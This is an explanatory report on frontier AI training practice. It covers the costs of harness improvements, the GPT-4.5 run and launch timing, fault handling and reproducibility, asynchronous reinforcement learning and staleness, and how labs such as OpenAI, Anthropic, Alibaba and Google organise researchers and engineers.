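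Retrieval has moved only partly into the model. Researchers at Ant Group built OneGen, a single model that finds documents and writes the answer, but the documents remain in an external store. Cohere trained its Command R models to work well with retrieved text but kept separate models for search. Schiestle and Imbrie expect that tools that must react to changing circumstances will need retrieval until models can learn continuously.

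These cases suggest that a lab can usually train a model to use working methods such as reasoning in steps or deciding when to search. Training can't teach the model the contents of a file that somebody will edit tomorrow, and the model still needs outside software to run a program or enforce a user's permissions. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code fits this pattern, since newer models need fewer instructions but still need tools.

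Building a technique in software can help a lab train it into a model later. OpenAI learned from chain-of-thought prompting that step-by-step reasoning was worth training, and the recursive harness produced the rollouts used to train Qwen3-8B to use the harness.

### How long a gain has to last

A lab can estimate whether a harness improvement is worth building before the next model arrives:

**weeks of use needed = cost of building ÷ (weekly benefit − weekly upkeep)**

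Suppose, with invented figures, that two engineers need four weeks to build a better way of compacting context, at a cost of $80,000. The lab's agents do 100,000 tasks a week at $1 of computing each, and the change cuts that bill by a tenth, saving $10,000 a week. Upkeep costs $2,000 a week, which leaves a net saving of $8,000. The work pays for itself after 10 weeks of use, or 14 weeks after the engineers start.

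If a new model makes the change useless 26 weeks after work starts, the lab gets 22 weeks of use and comes out $96,000 ahead. Twenty-six weeks is about the maximum age that Cherny gives for any part of Claude Code. If the model arrives after 12 weeks, the lab gets 8 weeks of use and loses $16,000. With ten times as many tasks and the same upkeep, the change would pay for itself in less than a week, so a company with heavy traffic can justify building improvements when a small one should wait for a better model.

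The benefit should also include any new tasks the agent can do, which may be worth far more than the computing it saves. The cost should include the value of the work the engineers would otherwise have done. If they are the only two people who can write chip code for a more efficient layer, a $96,000 profit may not justify delaying that layer.

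## Training runs as joint work between research and systems teams

A lab can change a harness on any day, but a large training run commits a cluster to one model shape and one set of training software for weeks or months. Researchers and systems engineers have to agree on both before the run starts. They also have to agree on a launch date and on which faults are serious enough to stop the run.

OpenAI has publicly discussed one such run, the training of GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) called it the company's largest and best model for chat. Unlike o1, it did not reason step by step before answering. That April, OpenAI published a conversation between Sam Altman, its chief executive, and three people who had worked on the model: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining; Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect;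 and Daniel Selsam, who worked on data efficiency and algorithms.

### Two years of work on GPT-4.5

The project began about two years before the conversation, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. The goal was loosely defined as a model ten times as smart as GPT-4, and it accompanied a tenfold increase in scale. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the recording, preparation started a year before training. Researchers and systems engineers began working closely together on the model's design six to nine months before launch.

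The team spent part of that time on large test runs. Hamamoto (2026), in *Behind GPT-4.5*, reports that the team started from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, then added new features one at a time and checked that each still helped as the runs grew. A scaling ladder also checks whether changes to a model's design keep helping at larger scales, but large test runs test the systems too, because some network and storage faults appear only on thousands of chips. Some features still scaled in ways that surprised the team during the main run.

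The research and systems teams chose the model's shape together and, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, also worked together on settings for the optimiser, the software that adjusts the parameters. Tootoonchian thinks no single part of a cluster is always the bottleneck. A team that designs the model and the system together can shift load from scarce resources to plentiful ones.

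When Microsoft AI enlarged its model from 23 billion to 35 billion active parameters, the chips no longer had room to keep the parameters they fetched from one another. Each chip had to discard them after use and fetch them again for the backward pass, and the extra traffic slowed training. Microsoft AI moved intermediate values into the host processors' memory, which left room on the chips for the fetched parameters. This and other improvements raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 18% to 20%.

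GPT-4.5 also needed more computing power than any one of OpenAI's clusters had, so the company trained it across several. The clusters all had to work on the same version of the parameters, and OpenAI changed how its software managed that shared state. Tootoonchian said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the software it had used for GPT-4.

Altman said the work took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. He was describing GPT-4.5 according to Deciphr AI's notes, but GPT-4 according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. Paino estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, since OpenAI had already used much of the GPT-4.5 software to train GPT-4o, a model of similar ability. Selsam agreed that rebuilding GPT-4 would be much easier, according to ITC.ua (2025). Most of the systems work for a record-sized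 run therefore seems reusable in later, smaller runs.

### When to launch

The GPT-4.5 team said it almost always starts training runs with many unresolved problems and tries to make progress on them during the run. The abstract of the AI Council conference talk *How Open Frontier Labs Actually Train Their Models* describes the choice of whether to spend a week optimising or "just start training".

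Suppose the invented lab's run would take 60 days at its current speed, and its engineers know how to make training 1.25 times as fast. The work would take 10 days if they delayed the launch. If they launched on time and had to keep the run going as well, it would take 15 days, plus half a day to stop the run and install the changes.

**Delay the launch: 10 + 60 ÷ 1.25 = 58 days**

**Launch now: 15 + 0.5 + (60 − 15) ÷ 1.25 = 51.5 days**

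Launching now finishes 6.5 days earlier. The 15 days of slow training get as much done as 12 days of fast training, whereas the main run makes no progress at all during a delay. More generally, launching now is quicker when

**days to build the fix during the run × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up) + days stopped < days of delay**

Here the left side is 3.5 days and the right side is 10. A delay would be quicker only if building the fix during the run took more than 47.5 days.

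This assumes the lab can apply the fix after the run has started, which it usually can't do with a new architecture. Architecture work should therefore take priority before launch, since many speed improvements can be made later.

If the system is fragile, a hidden fault could spoil 20 days of training after an early launch, so launching now remains faster on average only if the risk of such a fault is below about one in three. Delaying the launch also shortens the run's time on the cluster from 51.5 days to 48, and researchers can use the cluster for experiments while they wait, so a lab with many experiments in the queue loses less from a delay than the finishing dates suggest.

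Epoch AI describes OpenAI as under severe time pressure after GPT-4.5, partly because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding. A lab under such pressure may accept less efficient use of its chips to finish a training run sooner.

GPT-4.5's training run started very slowly. At one point the team's status tracker showed it finishing in about two years, and the estimate fell to something practical as the team fixed problems. The team must have expected to speed up the run when they launched it. Failures are most common early on with a new generation of chips, and become rarer as engineers learn how the hardware behaves. Engineers can learn some of this only from a full-size run, so the team could not have learned it by delaying the launch longer.

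After Reflection installed its batch of fixes during Beam's training run, the last 20% of steps took 3.4 days. At that pace, the whole run would have taken 17 days instead of 21.9. Other uses of the cluster accounted for at most 1.7 days of the difference, so Reflection could have delayed the launch by roughly three to five days to prepare the same fixes and still have finished at the same time. But the fixes included better alert thresholds and a different schedule for saving the model, and engineers probably needed to see the run fail before they could choose those well.

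The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the launch of a training run at Reflection as a software release, with one person responsible for it and a copy of the code that stays frozen except for approved fixes. Before using the full cluster, Reflection ran the final configuration on fewer chips and compared the loss, time per step and memory use with its estimates. Two people were then on call at all times.

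### Which faults to stop for

When something looks wrong but a run hasn't crashed, the research and systems teams have to decide whether to continue it. The GPT-4.5 team estimated that about half of the signs that looked really bad turned out to be harmless.

One fault in that run crashed the job between once in a hundred steps and once in a thousand. The team kept investigating it, along with several other bugs that seemed to have different symptoms, although it could have restarted the job each time and carried on. Team members voted on the most likely cause, and the correct one got the fewest votes. According to Deciphr AI, the fault was in a simple summing function in PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models. OpenAI mostly used custom chip code and fell back on PyTorch for unusual cases, so it ran a part of the function that few other users reached. Hamamoto adds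 that the fault depended on the data and made the program access the wrong part of memory. Fixing it removed all the symptoms the team had been investigating.

Microsoft saw several sudden jumps in MAI-Base-1's loss early in pretraining and did not intervene. The jumps mainly affected code and occurred when too many tokens went to a few experts. The loss soon recovered each time. Stopping to remove the data or change the settings would have delayed the run and might not have improved the final model.

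To make such decisions easier, Microsoft requires its pretraining runs to be exactly reproducible: two runs with the same chips, software and settings must produce models that are identical to the last bit. This is difficult because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips normally add numbers in whatever order they become available, so two runs diverge.

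Microsoft AI accepts lower model FLOPs utilization (MFU) so that it can reproduce training results exactly. It performs every sum in a fixed order, both within and between chips, and turns off a network switch feature that speeds up sums across chips. After a restart, its engineers compare the loss on the repeated steps with the original loss, and any difference shows that something has changed. If a strange result recurs exactly, the cause is probably in the data, the model or the software. If it doesn't, faulty hardware becomes more likely.

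Reflection checks that results agree on average rather than bit by bit. When it moves to another cluster, it tests whether the differences in loss at each step average out to zero. New chip code also has to go through the scaling ladder without materially changing the loss. Checking averages adds less overhead to the main run because the chips can add numbers in any order. But a fault as rare as the one in OpenAI's summing function could easily go unnoticed among the random differences.

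Monitoring a training run also slows it down. Researchers want to see how evenly work is spread across the experts and how large the numbers in each layer are, because problems can show up there before they show up in the loss. On about 6,000 chips, collecting these measurements added around 15 seconds to a training step, so Reflection did it only once every 100 steps. Its engineers then built a system that combined the measurements before sending them, which cut the added time to about 1 second. This let Reflection collect them every 10 steps while adding a similar amount of time to the whole run.

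Restarting after every fault becomes impractical as clusters grow. Beam's job recovered 103 times in 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, or about once per 1,300 chip-days. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every 19 minutes. Beam's job typically took 10 minutes to resume and another 50 to get back to 95% of full speed, so the larger job would almost never run at full speed. This estimate is rough, because power cuts and software errors don't all increase in proportion to the number of chips. Tootoonchian said GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what OpenAI's system could keep running. For the next tenfold increase, he wanted engineers to design fault tolerance together with the training method, so that failures would need less human attention.

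### How much of the chips' speed Beam and MAI-Base-1 used

Beam's pretraining MFU of 21% leaves out restarts, while the 18% average includes the slow periods after them. Neither counts the time when the job was not running, which lowers goodput instead. Multiplying 18% by the overall goodput of 77% gives about 14%, the share of the chips' peak speed that went into lasting progress over the 21.9 days. Using the 21% MFU and the 92.3% goodput from the end of the run would give 19%, but that figure leaves out the earlier failures and the slow restarts.

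Goodput of 77% means the run lost about five days. Other uses of the cluster took 1.7 of those days. If each of the 103 recoveries had taken the median 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step, they would have totaled 0.7 days. The remaining 2.6 days probably went to a few much longer outages and to repeating work done since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Reflection saved a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every 250 steps. Saving more often reduces the work lost in a crash but puts more load on the storage system.

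Microsoft's MFU of about 20% looks almost the same as Beam's 21%, but the two companies measure it differently.

| | Beam | MAI-Base-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in pretraining | 6,144 | about 8,200 |
| MFU in pretraining | 21% in steady running | about 20% |
| Peak speed used as 100% (FLOP per second) | 2.25×10^15 | 2.5×10^15 |
| Core attention arithmetic | Left out | Counted |
| Arithmetic | Mostly 16-bit | 8-bit for many large multiplications |
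| Speed per chip implied by the MFU (FLOP per second) | 4.7×10^14 | 5.0×10^14 |

Microsoft got slightly more arithmetic out of each chip, even though it gave up some speed for reproducibility. But it also used faster 8-bit arithmetic, which raises its figure because both companies measure against the 16-bit peak. The models also have different shapes, so the figures don't show which engineering team did better.

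Model research and systems work alternated at Microsoft. Whenever a new design lowered MFU, Microsoft optimised until it was back at 20% or above, which took more than twenty optimisations over four generations. Meanwhile, the efficiency gain from the model changes reached 1.69, but an outsider who looked only at MFU would see almost no progress.

### From a shortage of computing power to a shortage of data

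The team said that computing power had mostly limited OpenAI's research until GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 the supply of some kinds of data became the tighter limit. Altman said OpenAI was "no longer compute constrained" on the best models it could produce. Weights & Biases reports the team's estimate that people learn from language about 100,000 times as efficiently as models do. Selsam expected researchers to improve data efficiency by 10% or 20% at a time, as they had long done for computing.

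Altman's remark was about training GPT-4.5, not serving it. Customers paid 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers because it was so expensive to run.

A data shortage can reduce the value of systems engineering. If engineers double the FLOPs a cluster delivers but researchers have no new text, the lab can train a larger model or reuse the same text, and either will probably help less than fresh text would. To make better use of the added compute, researchers first have to find methods that learn more from each token by using more computation on it.

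Reinforcement learning is one way around the shortage, because the model produces much of its own training material by attempting tasks. The lab still needs good tasks and reliable ways to score them. Reflection, for example, started with several million tasks and kept nearly a million. Once a lab has the tasks and scoring methods, it can use more computing power to generate more rollouts for the model to learn from.

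### A serving system inside the training loop

Pretraining uses text that exists before the run starts, but in reinforcement learning the current model has to write the text during the run. One group of chips generates rollouts with the same kind of software that serves customers. A second group trains on the scored rollouts and sends the new parameters back to the first, and the loop repeats.

In Beam's reinforcement learning, up to 1,920 of the roughly 10,500 chips trained the model and up to 8,576 generated rollouts. The run produced 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or roughly 41 a second. If every rollout had taken the median time of 12 minutes, about 30,000 would have been in progress at any moment. The average number in progress was probably much higher, because some rollouts took far longer.

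The simplest way to run the loop is synchronously. The training chips wait until every rollout in a batch has finished, then update the model before any new rollouts start. The model therefore learns only from rollouts produced by its current version. But about 2% of Beam's rollouts took longer than an hour, so even a batch of 100 would have had an 87% chance of containing at least one. In about a fifth of training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours, and waiting for it would have left thousands of chips idle.

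Beam and MAI-Thinking-1 therefore used asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which generation and training run at the same time. The training chips train on whichever rollouts are finished while the others are still being generated. This keeps the chips busy, but the model has changed by the time the trainer uses a rollout.

### Staleness

Staleness is the number of updates between the version of the model that wrote a token and the version that learns from it. *COPC* (2026) calls it policy staleness, since "policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, which here is the model. Roughly,

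**staleness = time between writing a token and training on it ÷ time per update**

Suppose a rollout takes an hour, then waits 10 minutes for the trainer, which updates the model every 5 minutes. When the trainer uses the rollout, the model that generated the first token is 14 versions old, and the one that generated the last token is 2 versions old. If engineers make the trainer twice as fast and nothing else changes, the gaps grow to 28 and 4 versions. Faster training can therefore make the training data worse, so researchers have to know about the speed-up before they choose their settings.

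Beam's tokens were on average five versions old. Microsoft noticed that the longest rollouts were the stalest and were usually attempts at the hardest problems. As it raised the maximum rollout length to 128,000 tokens, it lowered the learning rate by a tenth to keep training stable. The model changed less with each update, which made old rollouts less out of date, but it presumably also learned more slowly.

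Stale rollouts cause trouble because reinforcement learning estimates how a small change to the model would affect its average score. That estimate should use rollouts the current model is likely to produce. An older version may have produced tokens that the current one almost never would, and rarely produced others that are now likely.

The usual correction is to weight each token by a ratio:

**importance ratio = token's probability under the current model ÷ its probability under the version that wrote it**

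If the old version gave a token a probability of 10% and the current one gives it 15%, the ratio is 1.5 and the trainer gives the token 1.5 times the weight. A strict correction for a whole rollout would multiply the ratios of all its tokens. If 1,000 tokens each had a ratio of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000, and that rollout would outweigh all the others. Labs usually apply the ratio to each token separately and limit its effect, which makes the estimate slightly wrong but far less erratic.

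In Microsoft's version, a token from a better-than-average rollout stops influencing the update once it is 2.5 to 5 times as likely as when the model wrote it. The limit moves within that range to keep the model's choices varied. A token from a worse-than-average rollout stops influencing the update once its probability falls to 0.4 times the original. The standard method sets no limit when a token's probability moves in the wrong direction, such as when a token from a bad rollout becomes more likely. Microsoft found that these cases sometimes caused enormous updates, so it capped the ratio of current to original probability at 50 for every token.

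*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes several alternatives. One method limits an average ratio for the whole rollout, and another ignores the most extreme tokens until the spread of ratios in the batch is small enough. The paper's own method, PACE, discards some finished rollouts before training, starting with the stalest. How many it can discard depends on how many are waiting. A lab using PACE would need to check which tasks it is discarding, since long attempts at hard problems are often the stalest.

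*COPC* argues that weighting tokens only partly corrects for stale rollouts, because they also distort the trainer's estimate of how much better or worse each choice was than expected. Its method corrects that estimate as well. The improvements persisted when rollouts were 64 updates old, and training was 1.7 times as fast as with a standard synchronous method. If the result holds for much larger models, engineers could let staleness rise well above Beam's average of five.

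All of these corrections depend on knowing the old probability, and *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that the model version needed to calculate it may no longer exist. The generating software records a probability for each token, but it differs slightly from the one the training software would calculate. By the time the rollout arrives, the trainer has updated the model and can't recalculate the old probability without a saved copy. If it uses the recorded probability instead, the ratio combines the effect of learning with the difference between the two programs, and the right correction for one may be wrong for the other.

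Reflection found that in Beam, a standard measure of the gap between the two programs' probabilities was about 40% of its usual value just after a restart, when the rollouts came from the current model. Staleness therefore probably accounted for about 60% of the usual gap, and differences between the programs for the rest.

### How the two teams manage staleness

Much of this work is record-keeping. To avoid very unlikely tokens, Beam and MAI-Thinking-1 choose each token from a shortlist of the most probable ones. When the training software recalculates a token's probability, it has to use the same shortlist, or it will include tokens the model could not have chosen. Microsoft found that ignoring this could make training collapse within a few steps. Engineers therefore have to store the shortlists and send them with the rollouts, which uses memory and network capacity.

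Reflection also reduces staleness by sending new parameters to the generating chips after every update. Rollouts in progress continue with the new parameters, so several versions of the model can contribute to one rollout, and Reflection records which version generated each token. After an update, the KV cache still contains values calculated with older parameters. Reflection keeps using this cache until the model's current turn ends, then recalculates it for the whole conversation. More frequent updates therefore make the rollouts fresher but give the generating chips more text to reprocess. Even though the cache supplied more than 94% of the input, the model processed more uncached input tokens than it generated during much of the run.

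The number of rollouts in progress is another setting that the two teams share. Reflection started more rollouts when Beam's training chips were idle and fewer when rollouts began to pile up or get too old. The right number changed with the mix of tasks, so a researcher who added longer tasks also changed the load on the serving system. Reflection set a time limit for each kind of task and discarded rollouts that exceeded it.

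Reflection's records showed that the largest source of staleness was uneven progress within groups of attempts at the same task. The trainer compares the attempts in a group to see which did better than average, so it has to wait until enough of them have finished. A quick attempt gets older while it waits for slow ones. Starting the attempts closer together or speeding up the slow ones might fix this, but shortening the queue after generation would not.

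Some failures were easier to contain because most of Beam's chips were generating rollouts, and engineers could replace a broken group of these chips while training continued. Failures of the training chips made up only about 16% of the total, but each required a restart. Reflection saved a 14.5-terabyte checkpoint every two steps, so a restart repeated at most two steps of training. When a fault disabled several racks at once, the run lost about 7% of one batch's rollout groups, which Reflection considered acceptable.

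Gradual damage is harder to undo. In Microsoft's early runs, small differences between the generating and training software built up until the model's performance suddenly collapsed. Returning to a checkpoint from just before the collapse often didn't work because the damage had begun many steps earlier. Microsoft instead took about a million successful rollouts from strong versions of the model, trained a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning to imitate them, and continued from there. It needed to do this less often after its engineers made the generating and training software agree more closely.

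The model's behaviour can also cause a crash that looks like a hardware or memory fault. Some of Beam's rollouts sent too many tokens to a few experts, and the chips holding those experts ran out of memory even though the text was within the length limit. In some cases the model had been repeating itself, but another case followed a change in the mix of tasks, with no repetition. The engineers' usual measurements of text length and total memory did not reveal the problem beforehand, so Reflection concluded that the engineers also had to monitor how the model was using its experts.

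## How labs organise researchers and engineers

Some of Beam's rollouts sent too many tokens to a few of the model's experts, and chips ran out of memory. The engineers saw the memory failures, but the cause was the model's behaviour. A lab will find such a cause sooner if the people who understand the memory already work with the people who understand the model, which depends largely on how the lab divides its staff into teams.

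Labs rarely explain how they organise researchers and engineers. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a newsletter post by a researcher at the non-profit lab Ai2, calls the leading labs' team structures a closely guarded secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from job adverts, interviews with managers and press reports about reorganisations. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese labs, have published far more about their models than about who reports to whom. No public study compares labs' structures with their results, and one would be hard to do because the labs also differ in chips, data and people.

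### Separate infrastructure departments

At OpenAI, a separate organisation builds much of the infrastructure and treats the teams that use it as customers. Ojstersek (2026) interviewed two of its leaders, Venkat Venkataramani and Emma Tang, for *How OpenAI Builds Infrastructure Teams*. The organisation's engineers look after tools for developers and researchers, the chips behind products such as ChatGPT, networking and storage, monitoring, and data. Much of this work serves products, so the people who run OpenAI's training clusters may work differently.

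A team that needs something from the infrastructure engineers sends them a request and then negotiates. The engineers might agree to deliver four of the five things the team wants in the following week. If the request is far from their current work, they first build a quick solution that is easy to replace, then spend one to three months on a better one. The team can continue its work sooner, but the engineers do part of theirs twice.

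Waiting matters most when work has to go back and forth:

**time to finish = rounds × (waiting time + working time)**

Suppose a researcher needs four versions of the chip code for a model layer, because each test turns up something to change. Each version takes an engineer two days, so an engineer on the researcher's own team would finish in 8 days. If every version first waits five days in another department's queue, the work takes 28 days, and an engineer who was twice as fast would only cut that to 24. A job that needed just one version would take 7 days instead of 2, which many projects could tolerate. Queues are therefore worst for co-design, where the model and the code keep changing in response to each other.

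However, a department makes better use of scarce specialists. If ten research teams each need a chip programmer one day a week, two people could in principle do all the work, while ten programmers placed one to a team would spend most of their time on something else. In practice the lab would want three or four, since two fully booked people would fall behind as soon as unexpected work came up.

AI coding tools may not shorten these queues as much as expected. Tang told Ojstersek that her engineers get a smaller boost from AI than product teams do, because they try to understand every line. One mistake in shared infrastructure can stop other teams' work.

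In an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Chen called making a model efficient to serve "fairly decoupled" from developing its core capability, which would make it suited to a separate team. That is true of a lot of serving code, which engineers can improve after the model is finished, but much less true of the KV cache, whose size depends mainly on an architecture the lab chose before training. Chen was speaking on the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was very expensive to serve.

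Interconnects recommends that labs add teams only where co-design isn't needed. For example, one team can work on post-training methods (those applied after pretraining) while another handles the model's character. But the post advises against separating engineers too far from training, because they have to build tools for the next model and can't know what it will need without talking to the researchers.

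### Engineers inside research teams

Anthropic advertises for engineers to join research teams directly. An undated job advert, *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team*, describes a team that aims to build an AI scientist and likes to "think across the whole model stack". If a researcher in such a team finds the test software too slow, the researcher or a colleague can fix it that afternoon. The company's current careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering.

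Anthropic's *Join our team* lists separate openings for engineers in machine-learning networks, sandboxes, research tools and low-level chip code. Few people could do all of these jobs well, so even a lab that mixes researchers and engineers has to decide which specialists each team gets and which it has to borrow from other teams.

Mixed teams can also duplicate the work of other teams. Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes a widely used family of open models, is one example. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* translates reports on the team by the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr. Alibaba Cloud's shared platform, PAI, had provided most of the infrastructure for Qwen and for other teams in the same laboratory. In mid-2025 Qwen began to build its own infrastructure team. Lin Junyang, who led Qwen, had argued that pretraining, post-training and infrastructure staff should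 work more closely together. Qwen was also making image and speech models, although the laboratory had other teams for both.

In early 2026 Alibaba planned to split Qwen into separate teams for pretraining, post-training, image understanding and image generation, and merge them with similar teams elsewhere in the laboratory. Lin, Qwen's head, resigned on 3 March. Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) also describes a disagreement over whether to combine or separate the training stages and how independent Qwen's infrastructure should be. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) reports another explanation for the resignation, that Alibaba had set Lin's team to compete with another on the same project. At a staff meeting on 4 March, executives called the reorganisation an expansion that would bring in more people and resources, and said Alibaba would coordinate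 model development and infrastructure across the whole group.

When a lab splits its team by training stage, the post-training team has to work with whatever base model the pretraining team hands over. A pretraining team judged only on its base model's loss would have little reason to keep the learning rate high at the end of pretraining, as Microsoft did to help reinforcement learning.

There is a practical case for the split, though. Interconnects points out that a lab does only a few big pretraining runs a year, so every pretraining improvement has to be ready for one of them, while the lab can improve post-training almost continuously. The two kinds of work need different schedules and perhaps different managers.

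Alibaba's competitors organise their teams in different ways. According to LatePost, ByteDance divides work on its main Doubao models by training stage and also has several teams compete on the same problem. Tencent put model training and infrastructure under one person, its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, an Interconnects account of visits in 2026, reports that researchers described ByteDance as the competitor they all feared and DeepSeek as the lab with the best research judgement. ByteDance's reputation suggests that dividing people by training stage is not always a mistake.

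### Teams formed around one model

A lab can also bring people together for one model and disband the group afterwards. Ai2 did this for Tülu 3, a set of post-training methods that it applied to Meta's Llama 3.1. Its post-training team worked on little else from mid-July 2024 until the release on 21 November. Tülu 3 had more than 20 authors, most of them researchers, and they evaluated about 1,000 saved versions of the model. OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale when researchers and systems engineers planned GPT-4.5 together.

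In such a team, the technical leads decide which experiments go into the final model. Everyone else can see what the model still does badly and work on that. According to Interconnects, this shared focus is the hardest part to arrange, because people have other projects and the company has other goals.

Starting and stopping also takes time. Interconnects estimates that a team working on the same problem all year would have finished Tülu 3 about a month sooner. Afterwards the group did not go straight to Tülu 4, because its members had other interests. A company that needs a new model every few months can't easily take such a break, and it needs somebody to maintain the tools that a temporary team leaves behind.

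The right mix of researchers and engineers depends on how much is unknown. Two to four engineers could apply the published Tülu methods to another model, by Interconnects' estimate, whereas finding new methods took a much larger group with more researchers. By the same reasoning, a lab copying a known architecture should hire a higher proportion of engineers than one inventing its own.

### One job title for everyone

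OpenAI gives its researchers and engineers the same title, "member of the technical staff". Bob McGrew, its former head of research, explained why in a 2025 podcast interview with Sequoia Capital, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Many of OpenAI's first employees came from Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, where people with PhDs were researchers and software engineers handled data and implementation. McGrew says the researchers there didn't feel free to write the code themselves, so they could not properly understand the systems side of their own research. The shared title also helped later, when OpenAI hired and trained researchers without PhDs.

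Anthropic has also used this title for both research and engineering hires, according to an older version of its careers page, *Join the team*. This removes a difference in status between the two groups, but their skills still differ. The page says that most candidates have either a lot of experience or very little in each field, and that the company adapted its interviews to this. It advises engineers to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews.

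Elon Musk abolished the title of researcher at xAI in July 2025 and made "engineer" the title for all technical staff, after an employee advertised for "researchers and engineers". He called the distinction a disguised "two-tier engineering system", according to NDTV. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that dropping the researcher role could harm fundamental innovation, according to Particle.news' *xAI Drops Researcher Title, Calls All Technical Staff Engineers*.

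OpenAI's title is neutral, but staff can tell from xAI's which kind of work the company values. xAI's title could attract people who like to build things and put off those who want to spend two years on an idea that may fail. This effect is hard to check because so much else at xAI was changing. By March 2026 the company was trying to rebuild its staff, and Fortune (2026) reported that Musk was looking through rejected job applications for people it should have hired.

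### Credit for work that nobody notices

Researchers and engineers who share a title can still differ over credit. McGrew says engineers generally assume they are building one product together, while researchers often come from universities, where the order of names on a paper affects careers. OpenAI sometimes listed the company as first author to avoid arguments over the order, which worked for a while but didn't suit every paper. As a manager, McGrew also had to ask people to share credit for a breakthrough they could have reached alone, because two or three of them working together would reach it sooner.

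The problem is worse when everybody contributes to a single model, since most ideas have to be left out. Interconnects warns against including someone's work just so they can point to a contribution. *Notes from inside China's AI labs* repeats a story that some labs have had to pay top researchers to stop complaining that their ideas were left out of the final model. It also repeats a rumour that Meta's Llama organisation collapsed under similar internal politics. Neither account is solid evidence, but the incentive they describe is real.

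Interconnects argues that Chinese labs suffer less from this, partly because many of their main contributors are students willing to do unglamorous work. A reader who works at one of the labs replied that rivalry between the labs is real and that people may have hidden it from a visitor.

Systems engineers have particular difficulty getting credit for maintenance, because its best result is often that nothing goes wrong. A manager who looked only at MFU might not have promoted any of the Microsoft engineers who kept it steady through four generations of models. Anthropic says that all its papers have engineers as authors, often listed first. This helps engineers whose work leads to a paper, but those who prevent crashes usually have nothing to publish.

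Status may be improving for some infrastructure engineers. In December 2025 Google made Amin Vahdat its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, reporting to chief executive Sundar Pichai. Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief of AI infrastructure buildout*, notes that such jobs had previously brought little recognition. Vahdat's 2022 account of how his team rebuilt Google's data-centre network had attracted little attention, though fast networks later became essential for training large models. A promotion at the top doesn't necessarily change how a company treats its on-call engineers, and labs don't publish how they decide those engineers' promotions.

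### Reorganising around the main model

Several large companies have moved research groups into the team that builds their main model. In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, and Pichai said one focused team with Google's computing power would speed up progress, according to Fortune (2023). In a later letter, quoted in Thurrott's *Google Announces a Major AI-Flavored Reorg*, Pichai credited the merger with accelerating the Gemini models and said Google had also unified its machine-learning infrastructure teams.

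Tencent did the same in two steps. In March 2026 it closed the AI Lab it had founded in 2016 and moved some of the staff to the team behind its Hunyuan models, as Caixin (2026) reported. The team for models that handle images and sound stayed separate until July, when Tencent merged it with the language-model team under Yao, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026).

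Bringing everyone together reduces handovers, but it also makes it harder to work on anything the next model doesn't need. Interconnects therefore recommends keeping long-term research outside the language-model team. OpenAI appears to have had trouble with this. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it wound down several projects that weren't about language models during a reorganisation. One person familiar with its research, quoted in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, said the company now treats language models as an engineering problem and that work outside the central teams becomes "increasingly political". Chen replied that OpenAI remains committed to long-term research and that putting research into products improves the science by providing faster feedback.

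Google's record shows that one can infer little about a lab's structure from its results. Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). The following April, co-founder Sergey Brin was urging hundreds of employees to move faster, and by August Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. Google had merged Brain and DeepMind before both the lead and the delay, so the merger can't explain the difference between them.

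That August, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Pichai. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google did not attribute the change to delays, although Pichai wrote that the company had to accelerate. Google has since partly credited organisational investment for a stronger model, but it made other changes in the same months.

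### Conway's law

The programmer Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that organisations design systems that copy their own lines of communication. If two teams rarely talk, the parts they build will probably connect in a simple, fixed way, because neither team can easily rely on the details of the other's work.

Evidence for this comes from ordinary software. *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) compared pairs of programs that did similar jobs. In each pair, a closely connected organisation wrote one program and a loosely connected group, such as open-source volunteers, wrote the other. The loosely connected group's program was more modular in every pair, meaning a change to one part was less likely to affect the others.

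The law should also apply to a lab's training and serving software, and it fits the range of models a company offers. Qwen once proposed merging with Wanxiang, the Alibaba team that made image and video models. The merger never happened and Qwen built its own image model, which left Alibaba with two overlapping lines of work, one per team.

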